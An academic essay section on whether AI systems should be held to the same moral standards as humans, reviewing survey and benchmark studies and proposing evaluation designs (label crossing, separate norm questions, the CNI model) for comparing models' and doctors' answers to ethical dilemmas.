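A grader can also agree with people about who behaved well but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. The models and people judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how ratings by the models and the smaller human group changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud.

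| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated the doctor who spoke up more favorably. But people rated that doctor as no more motivated to help others and somewhat more hostile, whereas every model rated the doctor as more motivated to help. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less closely related to character ratings than in people.

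A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when their verdicts differ. Across the four versions of the story, the character ratings of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.92 with people's, but the model rated a doctor who went to the press no better than one who kept quiet (4.08 against 4.09). Four averages are too few for the correlation to mean much.

A grader that attributes kinder motives than people do could agree with them about this doctor but disagree about whom to blame in another case. Wu and Dreher included no machine whistleblower, and a grader that agrees with people about human doctors might still attribute different motives to an AI than people would.

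### What to measure besides verdicts

Several philosophers and computer scientists now argue that a benchmark should measure more than whether a model reaches an acceptable verdict. According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Acceptable answers are evidence of performance, but Haas and colleagues argue that competence requires more, and that current tests don't establish the kind of competence that would justify deeper confidence in a model's moral reasoning.

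Snoswell and colleagues' survey of 69 papers shows that most tests focus on verdicts. All but one of the papers evaluated verdicts, while about half had models give reasons. Only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information, and only one tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information. Snoswell and colleagues want benchmarks to test this last ability, which they call moral sensitivity, along with the quality of a model's reasoning and whether it can adapt to different ethical frameworks. Where reasonable people disagree, they would check whether a verdict is reasonable and consistent rather than whether it matches a single correct answer.

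Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending a reasonable action that fits the weighing. They are more optimistic than Haas and colleagues about how well models do this. Their evidence comes from MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote a *rubric* for each dilemma, listing the points a good analysis should cover. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 when an AI grader compared their open-ended answers with these rubrics.

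Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks, since the philosophers listed considerations and the models wrote essays. When they asked the models to write rubrics too, the models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human rubrics. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement that rubrics be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

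The objection is fair and good evidence that the original scores understated what the models know. But the new measure may be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the human content, only eight points less than Claude Opus 4.6, although its essays scored 54 and Opus's scored 71. A model writing a list can mention many points without deciding how much each one matters. Zhu and Lazar say that their results only partly support the fourth ability, recommending an action.

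They also relied on AI graders throughout. To find considerations that appeared on only one side, they combined a measure of textual similarity with GPT-5.4's reading of both rubrics. Across 11 models, this produced 2.26 times as many considerations unique to the models as to the philosophers. GPT-5.4's rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44, and the next model's was 2.88. GPT-5.4 may have written the richest rubrics, but philosophers who didn't know who had written each one would be better judges of that.

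Despite these difficulties, scoring reasons could help address who is asked to act. If a model declines to choose between the two kidney patients and refers the case to a doctor, a test of agreement with the survey counts this as a failure. A rubric could give the model credit for explaining why a person should make the decision, but not for merely avoiding the question.

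## Which moral standard an AI should be held to

An evaluator who gives a model credit for leaving the kidney decision to a doctor assumes that machines and doctors have different duties, while one who marks the same answer wrong assumes that they don't. Psychologists can show that people judge the two differently and, to some extent, why, but whether people are right to do so is a question in ethics. The agent-type asymmetry is an error to remove only if they are wrong. Otherwise, an evaluator who removes it discards part of the correct answer.

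A "different standard" for AI can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the same principle applies to humans and machines but leads to different verdicts because the relevant facts differ. For example, if people should rescue others when they can do so without great danger to themselves, a lifeguard has to swim out to a drowning child, but a bystander who can't swim does not. In the stronger sense, a different principle applies to machines even when all the relevant facts are the same. Chen and Xie acknowledge that either could explain differences between judgments of people, robots and engineers.

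We can test whether a feature that is supposed to set machines apart calls for a separate moral principle by imagining a person with the same feature. If the verdict on that person changes in the same way, the feature matters, but machines don't need a principle of their own.

### The case for one standard

The miner on the side rail dies whether a repairman or a robot diverts the train. If he has a right not to be killed to save the four people on the train, it's hard to see why that right should depend on who is at the switch. The same goes for the four, who have as much to lose from a robot's inaction as from a repairman's.

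Duties depend on the agent as well as the victim. A father must feed his hungry daughter, while a stranger who walks past the house need not. The father's relationship with his daughter explains that difference, but the repairman and the robot have the same job at the same switch. The fact that the victims are equal in both cases doesn't prove that the verdicts must match, but anyone who wants different verdicts has to explain why.

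In Gill's research on cars, people found it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian to protect its passenger than for themselves to do so as drivers. If they were right, a motorist could gain permission to endanger pedestrians, without their agreement, just by choosing to buy a self-driving car. This seems to me a strong objection to any standard that is laxer for machines.

This argument has less force against a stricter standard for AI, but it still has some. If a hospital's AI program must meet a requirement that its staff need not meet, the hospital can avoid the requirement by leaving the decision to staff, even if more patients die as a result.

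Some philosophers deny that a machine and a person can perform the same act in the relevant sense. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues this from virtue ethics, the family of theories centered on character (*phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom). A good driver slows down near a school because she sees the children as a reason to. A self-driving car may slow down there too, but on this view it lacks the experience needed to act for that reason.

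The objection affects judgments of character, but not whether slowing down was right, because the children are just as safe either way. The question of which of two authors is more virtuous may have no comparable answer when one is a machine, even if both gave the same good advice.

### Four arguments for separate standards

#### Greater capacity

Machines can compare more options than people can, and do it faster, so perhaps we should demand better outcomes from them. The allocation of donated livers is a good test. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who used historical US data to simulate hundreds of possible allocation policies. One kind of policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. If the penalty grows in proportion to distance, the score is

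score = urgency − *k* × distance

Suppose Ana has an urgency of 38 and is 900 km away, while Ben has an urgency of 32 and is 100 km away. With *k* = 0.005, Ana scores 33.5 and Ben 31.5, so Ana gets the liver. With *k* = 0.01, Ana scores 29 and Ben 31, so Ben gets it. The order changes at *k* = 0.0075.

A computer can estimate how many patients would die under each value of *k*, and how unequal access would be between regions. It can also discard any policy that does worse than another on one measure and no better on any other. We can reasonably blame a hospital's program for choosing such a policy, while a doctor working from memory would have an excuse. But among the remaining policies, every gain in equality makes some other outcome worse, and computation can't determine how many lives that gain is worth. Bertsimas and colleagues left that choice to policymakers.

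Being good at the calculation also doesn't make an agent choose well. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, invoke the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a more intelligent agent need not be a more moral one. The capacity argument thus supports demanding that an AI make fewer avoidable mistakes, as we would demand of a doctor who had the program's data and time to use it, but it doesn't support demanding that the AI make utilitarian choices.

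Wang thinks machines may even lack a capacity that people have. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. Neither option seemed better to him, but they weren't equal either. A slightly better chance of helping the war effort would have settled a choice between equal options, but it wouldn't have settled his. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. A program that reduces everything to one score can't represent them, because if two options have equal scores, any improvement to one makes it the better option.

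If Wang is right, such a program should perhaps refer hard choices to people. However, a human coordinator who must apply a fixed points formula is in the same position. Wang also treats language models as a special case because they can consider several objectives and describe a choice as hard.

#### No fear or grief

People might excuse the repairman for doing nothing by saying that he couldn't bear to kill a man, but they can't say that of the robot. This may be why they blame the robot more for doing nothing. It doesn't show that the right choice is different for the robot, because the repairman's fear makes his failure easier to forgive but doesn't make it right.

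What an agent stands to lose can also affect its duties. Suppose a worker is trapped in a burning warehouse, and any firefighter who goes in has a one-in-three chance of dying. Most of us would admire a firefighter who went in and wouldn't condemn one who stayed outside. A robot that risks only an expensive repair should go in. A firefighter whose suit made the fire harmless should go in too, so the robot's stricter duty follows from an ordinary principle about how much danger anyone is obliged to accept.

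The argument is less useful for deciding between moral theories. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* suggests that because machines have no personal desires or self-interest, developers could program them to follow Kantian rules that people often break, such as never treating a person merely as a tool. But Chen and Xie mention that machines might be exempt from some of these rules because the rules presuppose human qualities. The absence of human feelings isn't enough to settle which view is right. It also doesn't remove human self-interest, since a carmaker has a commercial interest in programming its cars to protect their passengers.

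#### One decision copied many times

A repairman decides about one train, while the developer of a widely used model may in effect decide about thousands. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a choice in which the wrong answer kills one patient, and any doctor or program has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If 1,000 doctors decide independently, about 100 patients die, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If every hospital uses the same program and the cases are alike, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 1,000 patients die.

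The expected number of deaths is 100 with either the program or the 1,000 doctors. To hold the program to a stricter standard for this reason, we must think that a small chance of a very large loss is worse than a near-certain smaller one. This view is defensible, especially if no one would notice the error until it had spread. The best reply is that one program is easier to test before use and correct afterwards than 1,000 doctors.

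Copying also affects fairness when the right answer is in dispute. If 60% of doctors would favor the younger of two patients and 40% the older, the older patient has some chance of treatment, depending on the doctor. A program that always follows the majority gives the older patient no chance. An older patient might therefore prefer the chance differences between doctors, even though they are an odd basis for fairness.

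Like the program, a health minister who writes a triage protocol for every hospital in the country makes one decision that many others repeat. We expect more caution and consultation from the minister than from a doctor on a night shift. This suggests that evaluators have often chosen the wrong human comparison. It may be more relevant to compare a model that many hospitals will use with the person who writes the rules than with the person who applies them to one patient.

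#### Nobody to punish

A nurse who carelessly gives a patient ten times the right dose can lose her job and her license, but a dosing program that makes the same mistake has neither to lose. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems act at a speed and scale that make supervision difficult, and that social norms and institutions don't constrain them. One could conclude that machines need stricter rules in advance because punishing them afterwards won't work.

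*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* draws a useful comparison with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. She caused the damage, but she isn't morally responsible for it because she can't yet base her decisions on moral principles. We might hold her parent responsible instead. The shop owner still doesn't want any visitor, toddlers included, to break plates, and a sensible parent keeps the child away from the shelves.

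The hospital can likewise answer for the program, and can require a pharmacist to approve unusually large doses. Having nobody to punish is therefore a reason to limit what we entrust to machines and to decide beforehand who will answer for them, but not a reason to call the same overdose more or less wrong. Sometimes a patient will die even though the developer and the hospital were both careful, and nobody will be to blame. That is hard on the family, but it also happens when careful nurses make honest mistakes.

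### Fairness and total welfare

A separate moral standard for AI would do the most harm in allocating scarce medical resources. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, use *value fork* for a split between the values people want humans and AI to act on. Chen and Xie report that people more often thought an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than thought a human should, but they don't give the size of the difference.

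Suppose a hospital repeatedly has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. Each time, the first patient has a 70% chance of surviving with the drug and the second has a 50% chance. If the hospital always treats the first, 700 people survive for every 1,000 doses. If it tosses a coin, which gives both patients an equal chance of treatment, 600 survive. If people want doctors to treat the patient more likely to survive but want a program to toss the coin, a hospital that follows these wishes and replaces its doctors with the program would lose 100 more patients per 1,000 doses.

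Physicians already face this conflict. The University of Konstanz's *Efficiency and justice in resource scarcity?* describes it as a choice between random allocation, which seems to respect the equal worth of every life, and triage based on a severity score, which studies suggest reduces deaths. Someone who favors a coin flip only for the program has to explain why equality matters more when a program decides. The best available explanation is the worry about copying: without the coin flip, the second kind of patient would never get the drug from any hospital using the program. But a national protocol for doctors would have the same effect, so this explanation again compares a policy for the program with a single decision by a doctor.

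People could also give different answers for humans and AI because they imagine different situations. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) points out that medical crisis standards call for the greatest total benefit in emergencies, whereas normal practice favors the worst-off. The paper describes such rules with a single mathematical function in which aversion to inequality depends on how well off people are overall, so one standard gives different answers in different conditions. If people picture an overwhelmed ward when they read "doctor" and a system running quietly in the background when they read "AI", they could apply the same rule to both and still give different answers. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could check it by stating how severe the shortage is.

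### Adding the engineers

Chen and Xie's experiment on the miners' dilemma varied whether people thought about a single decision or about the engineers behind it. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults in August 2025, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. One group judged the repairman and another judged the robot. A third judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth also read about the programmed robot, but judged whether the engineers were permitted to program it to divert the train and whether they should.

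| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups differed significantly on both questions (*p* = .034 and *p* = .006). Mentioning the engineers lowered support for diverting the train, but the evidence for this is stronger in some comparisons than in others. The next table gives the differences in percentage points.

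| Comparison | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed robot minus repairman | −9.3 (*p* = .027) | −4.8 (*p* = .233) |
| Engineers minus repairman | −8.2 (*p* = .050) | −7.8 (*p* = .058) |
| Programmed robot minus robot | −9.2 (*p* = .029) | −10.4 (*p* = .008) |
| Engineers minus robot | −8.1 (*p* = .053) | −13.4 (*p* = .001) |

The second row is the most relevant to developers who want a model to act as a person should, and both of its results are borderline. The clearest results come from comparisons with the unexplained robot on the "should" question, where that robot had the highest score. The researchers made ten comparisons, including two between the repairman and the robot. A strict correction for that many tests would require a *p*-value below .005, and only the last result in the table meets that threshold. The effect is plausible and worth trying to replicate, but the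 abstract's "markedly more deontological" is too strong. More than 60% of every group still favored diverting the train.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but object to making it a standing rule, as programming does. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all, whatever the rule.

The participants' written reasons give each explanation a little support. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort these reasons into themes, and they rightly treat this analysis as exploratory. Among those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% objected that robots shouldn't make life-or-death decisions, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the unexplained robot and 5.6% of those who judged the engineers. Those who judged the engineers mentioned the difference between killing and letting die more often (12.0%, against 7.2% for each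 robot). The two groups who read about engineers gave similar percentages, but perhaps for different reasons.

A fifth group could help separate the explanations by judging a repairman whose company handbook orders him to divert the train in all such cases. If support for him also fell, people would be objecting to the rule. If it stayed at the repairman's usual level, they would more likely be objecting to the machine.

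### Three possible targets

Chen and Xie distinguish three sets of norms that a developer could use as a target:

- The first (T1) covers how a human should act in the situation.
- The second (T2) covers how an AI system should act in the same situation.
- The third (T3) covers how designers should program an AI system to act in it.

The last two can differ, even though a robot that diverts the train does so because of how engineers built it. We already accept similar differences elsewhere. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital may be right to run a red light on an empty street, while legislators may be right not to write that exception into the traffic code. They have to consider everyone who would use it, including people who misjudge how empty the street is. Engineers are in the legislators' position, and unlike the repairman, they have time to think.

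Each target has a weakness. People know the norms for human conduct well, but those norms may rest on human limits that a machine doesn't share. Norms for AI systems could take account of such differences, but someone would first have to work them out. Norms for designers fit what developers do and the worry about copying, but they may not answer an evaluator's question. For example, someone who thinks engineers should leave the decision to a human operator hasn't said what the robot should do if the operator doesn't answer.

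T2 is also less well defined than it sounds. Of the participants who judged the programmed robot, 61.8% found diverting the train permissible, compared with 71.1% of those who judged the robot whose makers weren't mentioned. Both robots are AI systems, and every robot has makers, so a developer who wants to follow popular norms for AI could use either figure. The figures give no basis for choosing between them.

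The choice of target makes little practical difference in this dilemma, because a majority favors diverting the train under all three. It would matter if a developer wanted a model to match the exact percentages, or in cases such as allocating scarce medicine, where the majority view might depend on the target.

### Why surveys can't choose the target

A survey can show what people think a robot should do, but their answers may rest on false beliefs about robots, and even fully informed people can be wrong. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider a more general reason for doubt. If evolution shaped our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, those beliefs may not track what is right. This doubt applies as much to norms for people as to norms for machines, so it can't favor one standard over another, but it does count against treating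 any standard as correct just because it is popular.

Popular support also doesn't settle who should decide when people disagree. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving a model values: collecting the public's moral opinions, training on human feedback, and training on a written set of principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the model's answers are right, or enough political legitimacy to impose them.

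*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues for aligning AI with moral principles, partly because principles can cover interests that people's wishes leave out, such as those of animals and future generations. But someone still has to specify the principles, and someone has to choose who does so.

Researchers could survey the public on which of Chen and Xie's three targets to use, but the results might also change with the wording. Chen and Xie's own questionnaire shows how easily wording can create an apparent double standard. Participants rated how important various moral concerns were for judging human behavior and for judging AI. All four groups rated "purity" higher for AI, by 1.3 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. But the purity question for humans was about whether an act violates "sacred standards", while the one for AI was about uses that violate human dignity.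 Many people care about dignity but not about the sacred, so this gap may have little to do with AI.

Public opinion still matters. People who have to live with a system deserve to be heard about it, and a transplant service that loses their trust may lose donors. Their views are good evidence of what they will accept. When a survey shows that people judge machines and humans differently, the next step is to look for a fact about the machine that would justify the difference, and then to ask whether we would judge a person as we judge the machine if that fact were true of them.

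### What an evaluator can do with the difference

In the earlier invented survey, 80% of people wanted a program to draw lots for a kidney, while 80% wanted a human coordinator to give it to the younger patient. Suppose the other 20% wanted the coordinator to draw lots. A model that draws lots then agrees with 20% of people by the human norm and 80% by the norm for programs.

An evaluator can remove the asymmetry by judging both agents by one norm, usually the human one. This suits a model that advises a coordinator, because a person will make the decision. It also makes sense when the asymmetry rests on a false belief about machines. A high score supports the conclusion that the model's choices are as good as a person's *by the norms for people*. But if programs should draw lots, the evaluator will have marked down a model that draws lots for doing the right thing.

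Keeping separate moral standards for humans and AI means judging each by the norm people hold for it. A hospital needs the resulting score if it wants to know whether patients will accept its program. But it can't use the score to show that the program decides as its coordinators do, because the program and the coordinators could follow different rules and each have 80% support.

The evaluator can also report both scores and, if the system will make the same decision many times, a third for what designers should do. On Chen and Xie's "should" question, a system that diverts the train would have the support of 73% of people by the norm for a repairman, 79% by the norm for a robot and 65% by the norm for engineers, so most people favor diverting it under all three norms. For the kidney program, reporting the scores of 20% and 80% separately would show that the result depends on which norm applies,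 which an average of 50% would hide.

Reporting both scores is the best default when nobody has settled which norm is right, but the hospital still has to decide whether to install the program. Because the hospital is choosing a rule for many future patients, it should start with the question for designers and be able to explain its reasons to the patients who lose the draw.

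## Evaluation designs that detect and correct for the difference

Suppose a hospital wants to compare a model's answers to ethical dilemmas with its doctors' answers, and to score them under more than one norm. It has to measure how far raters' standards for people and machines differ. Longer answers, weaker human writers or a label that raters don't believe can also affect the scores, and the hospital has to avoid mistaking these effects for a difference in standards. The eight steps below deal with these problems.

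### 1. State which standard the score reflects

Before collecting ratings, the hospital should say whether it will judge the model by the norms for people, AI systems or the designers of AI systems. If it decides afterwards, it can pick whichever standard makes the model look best. It should also say whether the model is making a decision, giving advice or predicting what people would do. For example, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave language models dilemmas about whether to report someone, and asked separately whether reporting was right, whether people do report and whether the model itself would.

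This step costs almost nothing and tells readers how to interpret the score, but it can't show that the hospital chose the right standard.

### 2. Show every answer under both labels

The hospital collects both utilitarian and non-utilitarian answers from its doctors and from the model. For each answer, it tells some raters, chosen at random, that a doctor wrote it and tells the others that an AI did. This *crosses* the true author, the label and the choice, meaning that every combination of the three occurs. The table gives invented average ratings out of 100.

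| Answer | Labelled as a doctor's | Labelled as an AI's | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's, not utilitarian | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Doctor's, utilitarian | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| Model's, not utilitarian | 66 | 58 | −8 |
| Model's, utilitarian | 61 | 63 | +2 |

Each row compares identical texts, so their quality cancels out. In the rating model, the label's effect is *t* on non-utilitarian answers and *t* + *g* on utilitarian ones, so *t* is −8 and *g* is 2 − (−8) = 10. Under either label, the model's answers are 6 points better than the human ones. The table's estimate of *b* is less reliable, because the utilitarian answers are different texts from the others and may be better or worse written.

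If the hospital had used only accurate labels, it would have seen the model trail by 2 points on non-utilitarian answers (58 against 60) and lead by 8 on utilitarian ones (63 against 55). It could not have worked out from those scores that the model's answers were 6 points better in both cases.

If the hospital wants to judge the model by the norms for people, it can use the ratings given under the doctor's label. It can also correct later ratings that carry accurate labels by subtracting *t* + *g*·*p*, where *p* is the share of dilemmas in which the model makes the utilitarian choice. If that share is 30%, *t* + *g*·*p* is −8 + 3 = −5, and subtracting it adds 5 points to the model's score. The correction holds only for similar dilemmas and raters.

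An evaluation that uses only accurate labels can miss both the effect of who wrote a reply and the effect of who people believe wrote it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on emotional support in which people generally found AI-written replies more supportive than human ones, but felt more heard when they believed a human had replied. With accurate labels, the two effects canceled out and the human and AI replies tied.

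None of the evaluations of moral answers described so far crosses all three factors. Myers and Everett varied the label and the recommendation but not the true author, while Garcia and colleagues varied the true author but gave no labels. Some further evidence suggests that the label's effect depends on the choice. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, published by Springer Nature Communities, reports that people don't simply prefer human or AI judges of behavior, and that whether they accept an AI's moral judgment depends on what the judgment is.

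The wording of the label also needs care. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports experiments, the first with 1,976 Americans, that put AI labels on headlines by both humans and AI. People were skeptical even of labeled headlines that humans had written, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. If a doctor will check a model's answers before anyone uses them, an evaluation that labels the answers only as "AI" will measure reactions to answers that no doctor has checked.

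Some answers make sense under only one of the two labels. For example, a model may decline to choose between two patients because it is an AI, which a doctor could not say. Deleting the statement that it is an AI would remove the model's reason for declining, so the hospital should rate such answers separately and report how many there were.

### 3. Match the writing and find strong human competitors

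Crossing the labels removes their effect from the comparison between the doctors and the model, but raters may still prefer the model's answers because they are longer or more polished. The hospital can reduce this by giving the doctors and the model the same word limit and having one editor put all the answers into the same plain style. Garcia and colleagues rewrote only the AI's justifications, which made the change in ratings harder to interpret. A human editor is safer, because an AI editor could make the doctors' answers sound like the model's.

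Editing can remove reasons along with polish, so someone who hasn't seen the ratings should list the reasons in each answer before and after editing and check that the two lists match. The hospital should also have the unedited answers rated. If the model leads by 6 points before editing and by 2 afterwards, and no reasons were lost, style probably accounts for about 4 of the 6 points, though no editor can separate style from substance completely.

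The human answers should come from people whose advice someone would seek. *Third-party evaluators* used experts, and beating experts is more impressive than beating students answering for course credit. The doctors should have enough time and the same information as the model. If the hospital picks the best of five answers from the doctors, it should pick the best of five from the model in the same way. For a model that will apply one policy to thousands of patients, the people who write the hospital's protocols are a better comparison than its doctors. Beating one of these groups doesn't show that the model would beat the others.

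### 4. Ask about the source after the rating

Asking raters who they think wrote an answer makes them think about AI, so the question should come after the rating. The choices should include "an AI" and "not sure".

Most people seem to believe a simple authorship label. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written messages about public policies. Of the participants who saw an AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw a human label. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An evaluator who wants raters to apply the norms for people therefore can't rely on leaving the label off.

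Raters also guess who wrote a text from their own ideas about how people and machines write. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge fallacies in comments, some participants who saw a human label suspected an AI because the comments were so polished or generic, while some who saw an AI label suspected a human because of typing errors or emotional language.

Adjusting for raters' beliefs about who wrote each answer, by comparing only answers they attributed to the same kind of author, can create a difference where there is none. Suppose the doctors and the model each write 50 good answers, which raters score 80, and 50 bad ones, which they score 40. The raters see no labels and have no bias against AI, but they tend to assume that bad answers come from machines, and they sometimes recognize the model's style. They attribute to an AI all of the model's bad answers,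 half of its good ones, and half of the doctors' bad ones. They attribute the rest to a human. Among answers attributed to an AI, the model then averages about 53 and the doctors 40. Among those attributed to a human, the model averages 80 and the doctors about 67. The model scores higher in both comparisons, even though its answers are no better overall.

| True author | Average if raters thought an AI wrote it | Average if raters thought a doctor wrote it | Overall average |
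|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53.3 (75 answers) | 80.0 (25 answers) | 60 |
| Doctors | 40.0 (25 answers) | 66.7 (75 answers) | 60 |

The answers are equally good overall, but after the adjustment the model appears to lead by 13.3 points because only its good answers passed as a doctor's. Raters also appear biased against AI, since answers they attributed to an AI average 50 and answers they attributed to a doctor average 70, but no rater took off points for the source.

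The same problem affects a finding in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. The more raters believed that an AI had edited a reply labeled as human, the less empathetic they found it. They may have formed a low opinion of the reply first and suspected AI editing because of it.

It is safer to compare raters by the label they were randomly given and then adjust for how much the label changed their beliefs. In the policy experiment, 94.6% believed the AI label, and at most 10.7% of those with a human label thought an AI was the author, so the label changed beliefs by at least 84 percentage points. If believing that an AI wrote an answer lowers its rating by 10 points, the ratings under the two labels will differ by at least 8.4 points, and dividing 8.4 by 0.84 recovers the 10. This assumes that the label affects ratings only through belief, which fails if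 raters who see through a false label mark the answer down because they feel deceived.

### 5. Limit what each rater sees

Each rater should judge only answers labelled as doctors' or only answers labelled as an AI's. This avoids order effects like those in the 2015 experiments, and it avoids giving away the purpose of the study by showing a rater the same answer under both labels.

If the hospital can't recruit enough raters for this, each rater can judge both kinds of author in random order. The hospital should then separately analyze each rater's ratings of the first kind they judged. Raters gave those ratings before judging the other kind, so they provide a comparison between raters. The later ratings show how people's judgments change once they are thinking about both kinds of author. Neither arrangement stops raters from grading an AI against other AIs and a doctor against other doctors.

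### 6. Ask about norms, wrongness and blame separately

Evaluators should ask raters what the agent ought to do before telling them what it did. They should ask about wrongness and blame afterwards, preferably with different raters, because someone who has just said that a doctor should act may feel bound by consistency to blame the doctor for not acting. They should report the answers to each question separately, since the ranking of humans and machines can differ from one question to another.

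Similar questions can measure different things. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people follow moral rules more closely when they judge whether an act is acceptable, and have a stronger general preference for doing nothing when they decide what they would do themselves. An evaluator who asks "Would you do it?" about people and "Is it acceptable?" about a machine could mistake this difference in responses for a double standard.

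The response scale should also be the same for humans and AI. *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* used a five-point scale for trust in people and an eleven-point scale for trust in AI, and recommends that future studies use the same scale for both.

Every rater should also have the option to say that a question makes no sense for this agent, so that people who refuse to blame any machine don't enter a zero. The raters who do score the machine still won't be fully comparable with those who judged a human.

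### 7. Use dilemmas that separate outcomes, rules and action

In the miners' dilemma, the choice with the best total outcome also breaks a rule and requires action. Gawronski and Ng use psychopathy to illustrate the problem of confounding outcomes with rules. People with more psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person for five, probably because they care less about harming someone, not because they care more about the five. To illustrate the problem of confounding rules with action, Gawronski and Ng describe a man who is about to fall off a footbridge into the path of a trolley. His fall would save five people, but the agent can grab his arm. Someone who would neither push a man off the bridge nor grab this one may simply prefer not to act.

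Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own trolley and footbridge experiments can't rule out such preferences, and point to the *CNI model* as a remedy. It estimates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *C* is sensitivity to consequences.
- *N* is sensitivity to moral norms.
- *I* is the general preference for inaction. Above 0.5 it favors inaction, and below 0.5 it favors action.

The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma that Gawronski and Ng reproduce, a hospital director in a developing country has to decide what to do about a foreign student with a contagious virus.

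| Version | What the director can do | What the virus does to others | Moral rule | Best total outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the student a drug that stops the spread but will kill her | Kills old people and children | Don't act | Act |
| 2 | Give her the same drug | Causes severe stomach cramps | Don't act | Don't act |
| 3 | Take her out of quarantine for treatment at home, without which she will die | Causes severe stomach cramps | Act | Act |
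| 4 | Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment | Kills old people and children | Act | Don't act |

Only the first version has the structure of the miners' dilemma. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of people who favor acting in each version, the equations, as Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, write them out, are

*p*₁ = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

*p*₂ = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

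*p*₃ = *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

*p*₄ = (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

In the model, a response comes from up to three stages. With probability *C*, the person picks the best total outcome. If not, the person follows the rule with probability *N*. If neither happens, the person favors inaction with probability *I*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C* = *p*₁ − *p*₂. Subtracting the second from the fourth gives (1 − *C*)*N* = *p*₄ − *p*₂, and *I* then follows from *p*₂. Real data rarely fit all four equations exactly, so researchers use software to find the values that fit best.

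Suppose *C* = 0.30, *N* = 0.40 and *I* = 0.50 when people judge what a human director should do. If support for acting in the first version rises from 51% to 59% when the director is an AI, a change in any one of the three numbers could have produced the rise.

| Who directs the hospital | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 51% | 21% | 79% | 49% |
| AI, with less tolerance for inaction (*I* = 0.30) | 59% | 29% | 87% | 57% |
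| AI, with less weight on rules (*N* = 0.16) | 59% | 29% | 71% | 41% |
| AI, with more weight on consequences (*C* = 0.42) | 59% | 17% | 83% | 41% |

An evaluator who used only the first version would conclude that people want a more utilitarian AI, even though the other versions could show that they just want it to act rather than do nothing.

To compare two groups, researchers fit the model with separate values of *C*, *N* and *I* for each group, then force one of the three to be equal in both and test whether the fit becomes significantly worse. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* compared people with and without signs of internet addiction this way. *N* was lower in the addicted group (0.197 against 0.364, *p* < .001), while *C* and *I* did not differ significantly. The same analysis would work for raters who see a human label and raters who see an AI label. According to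 Gawronski and Ng, researchers have already changed "You are the director" to "Chris is the director" to study judgments of other people, and the scenario could name an AI instead of Chris.

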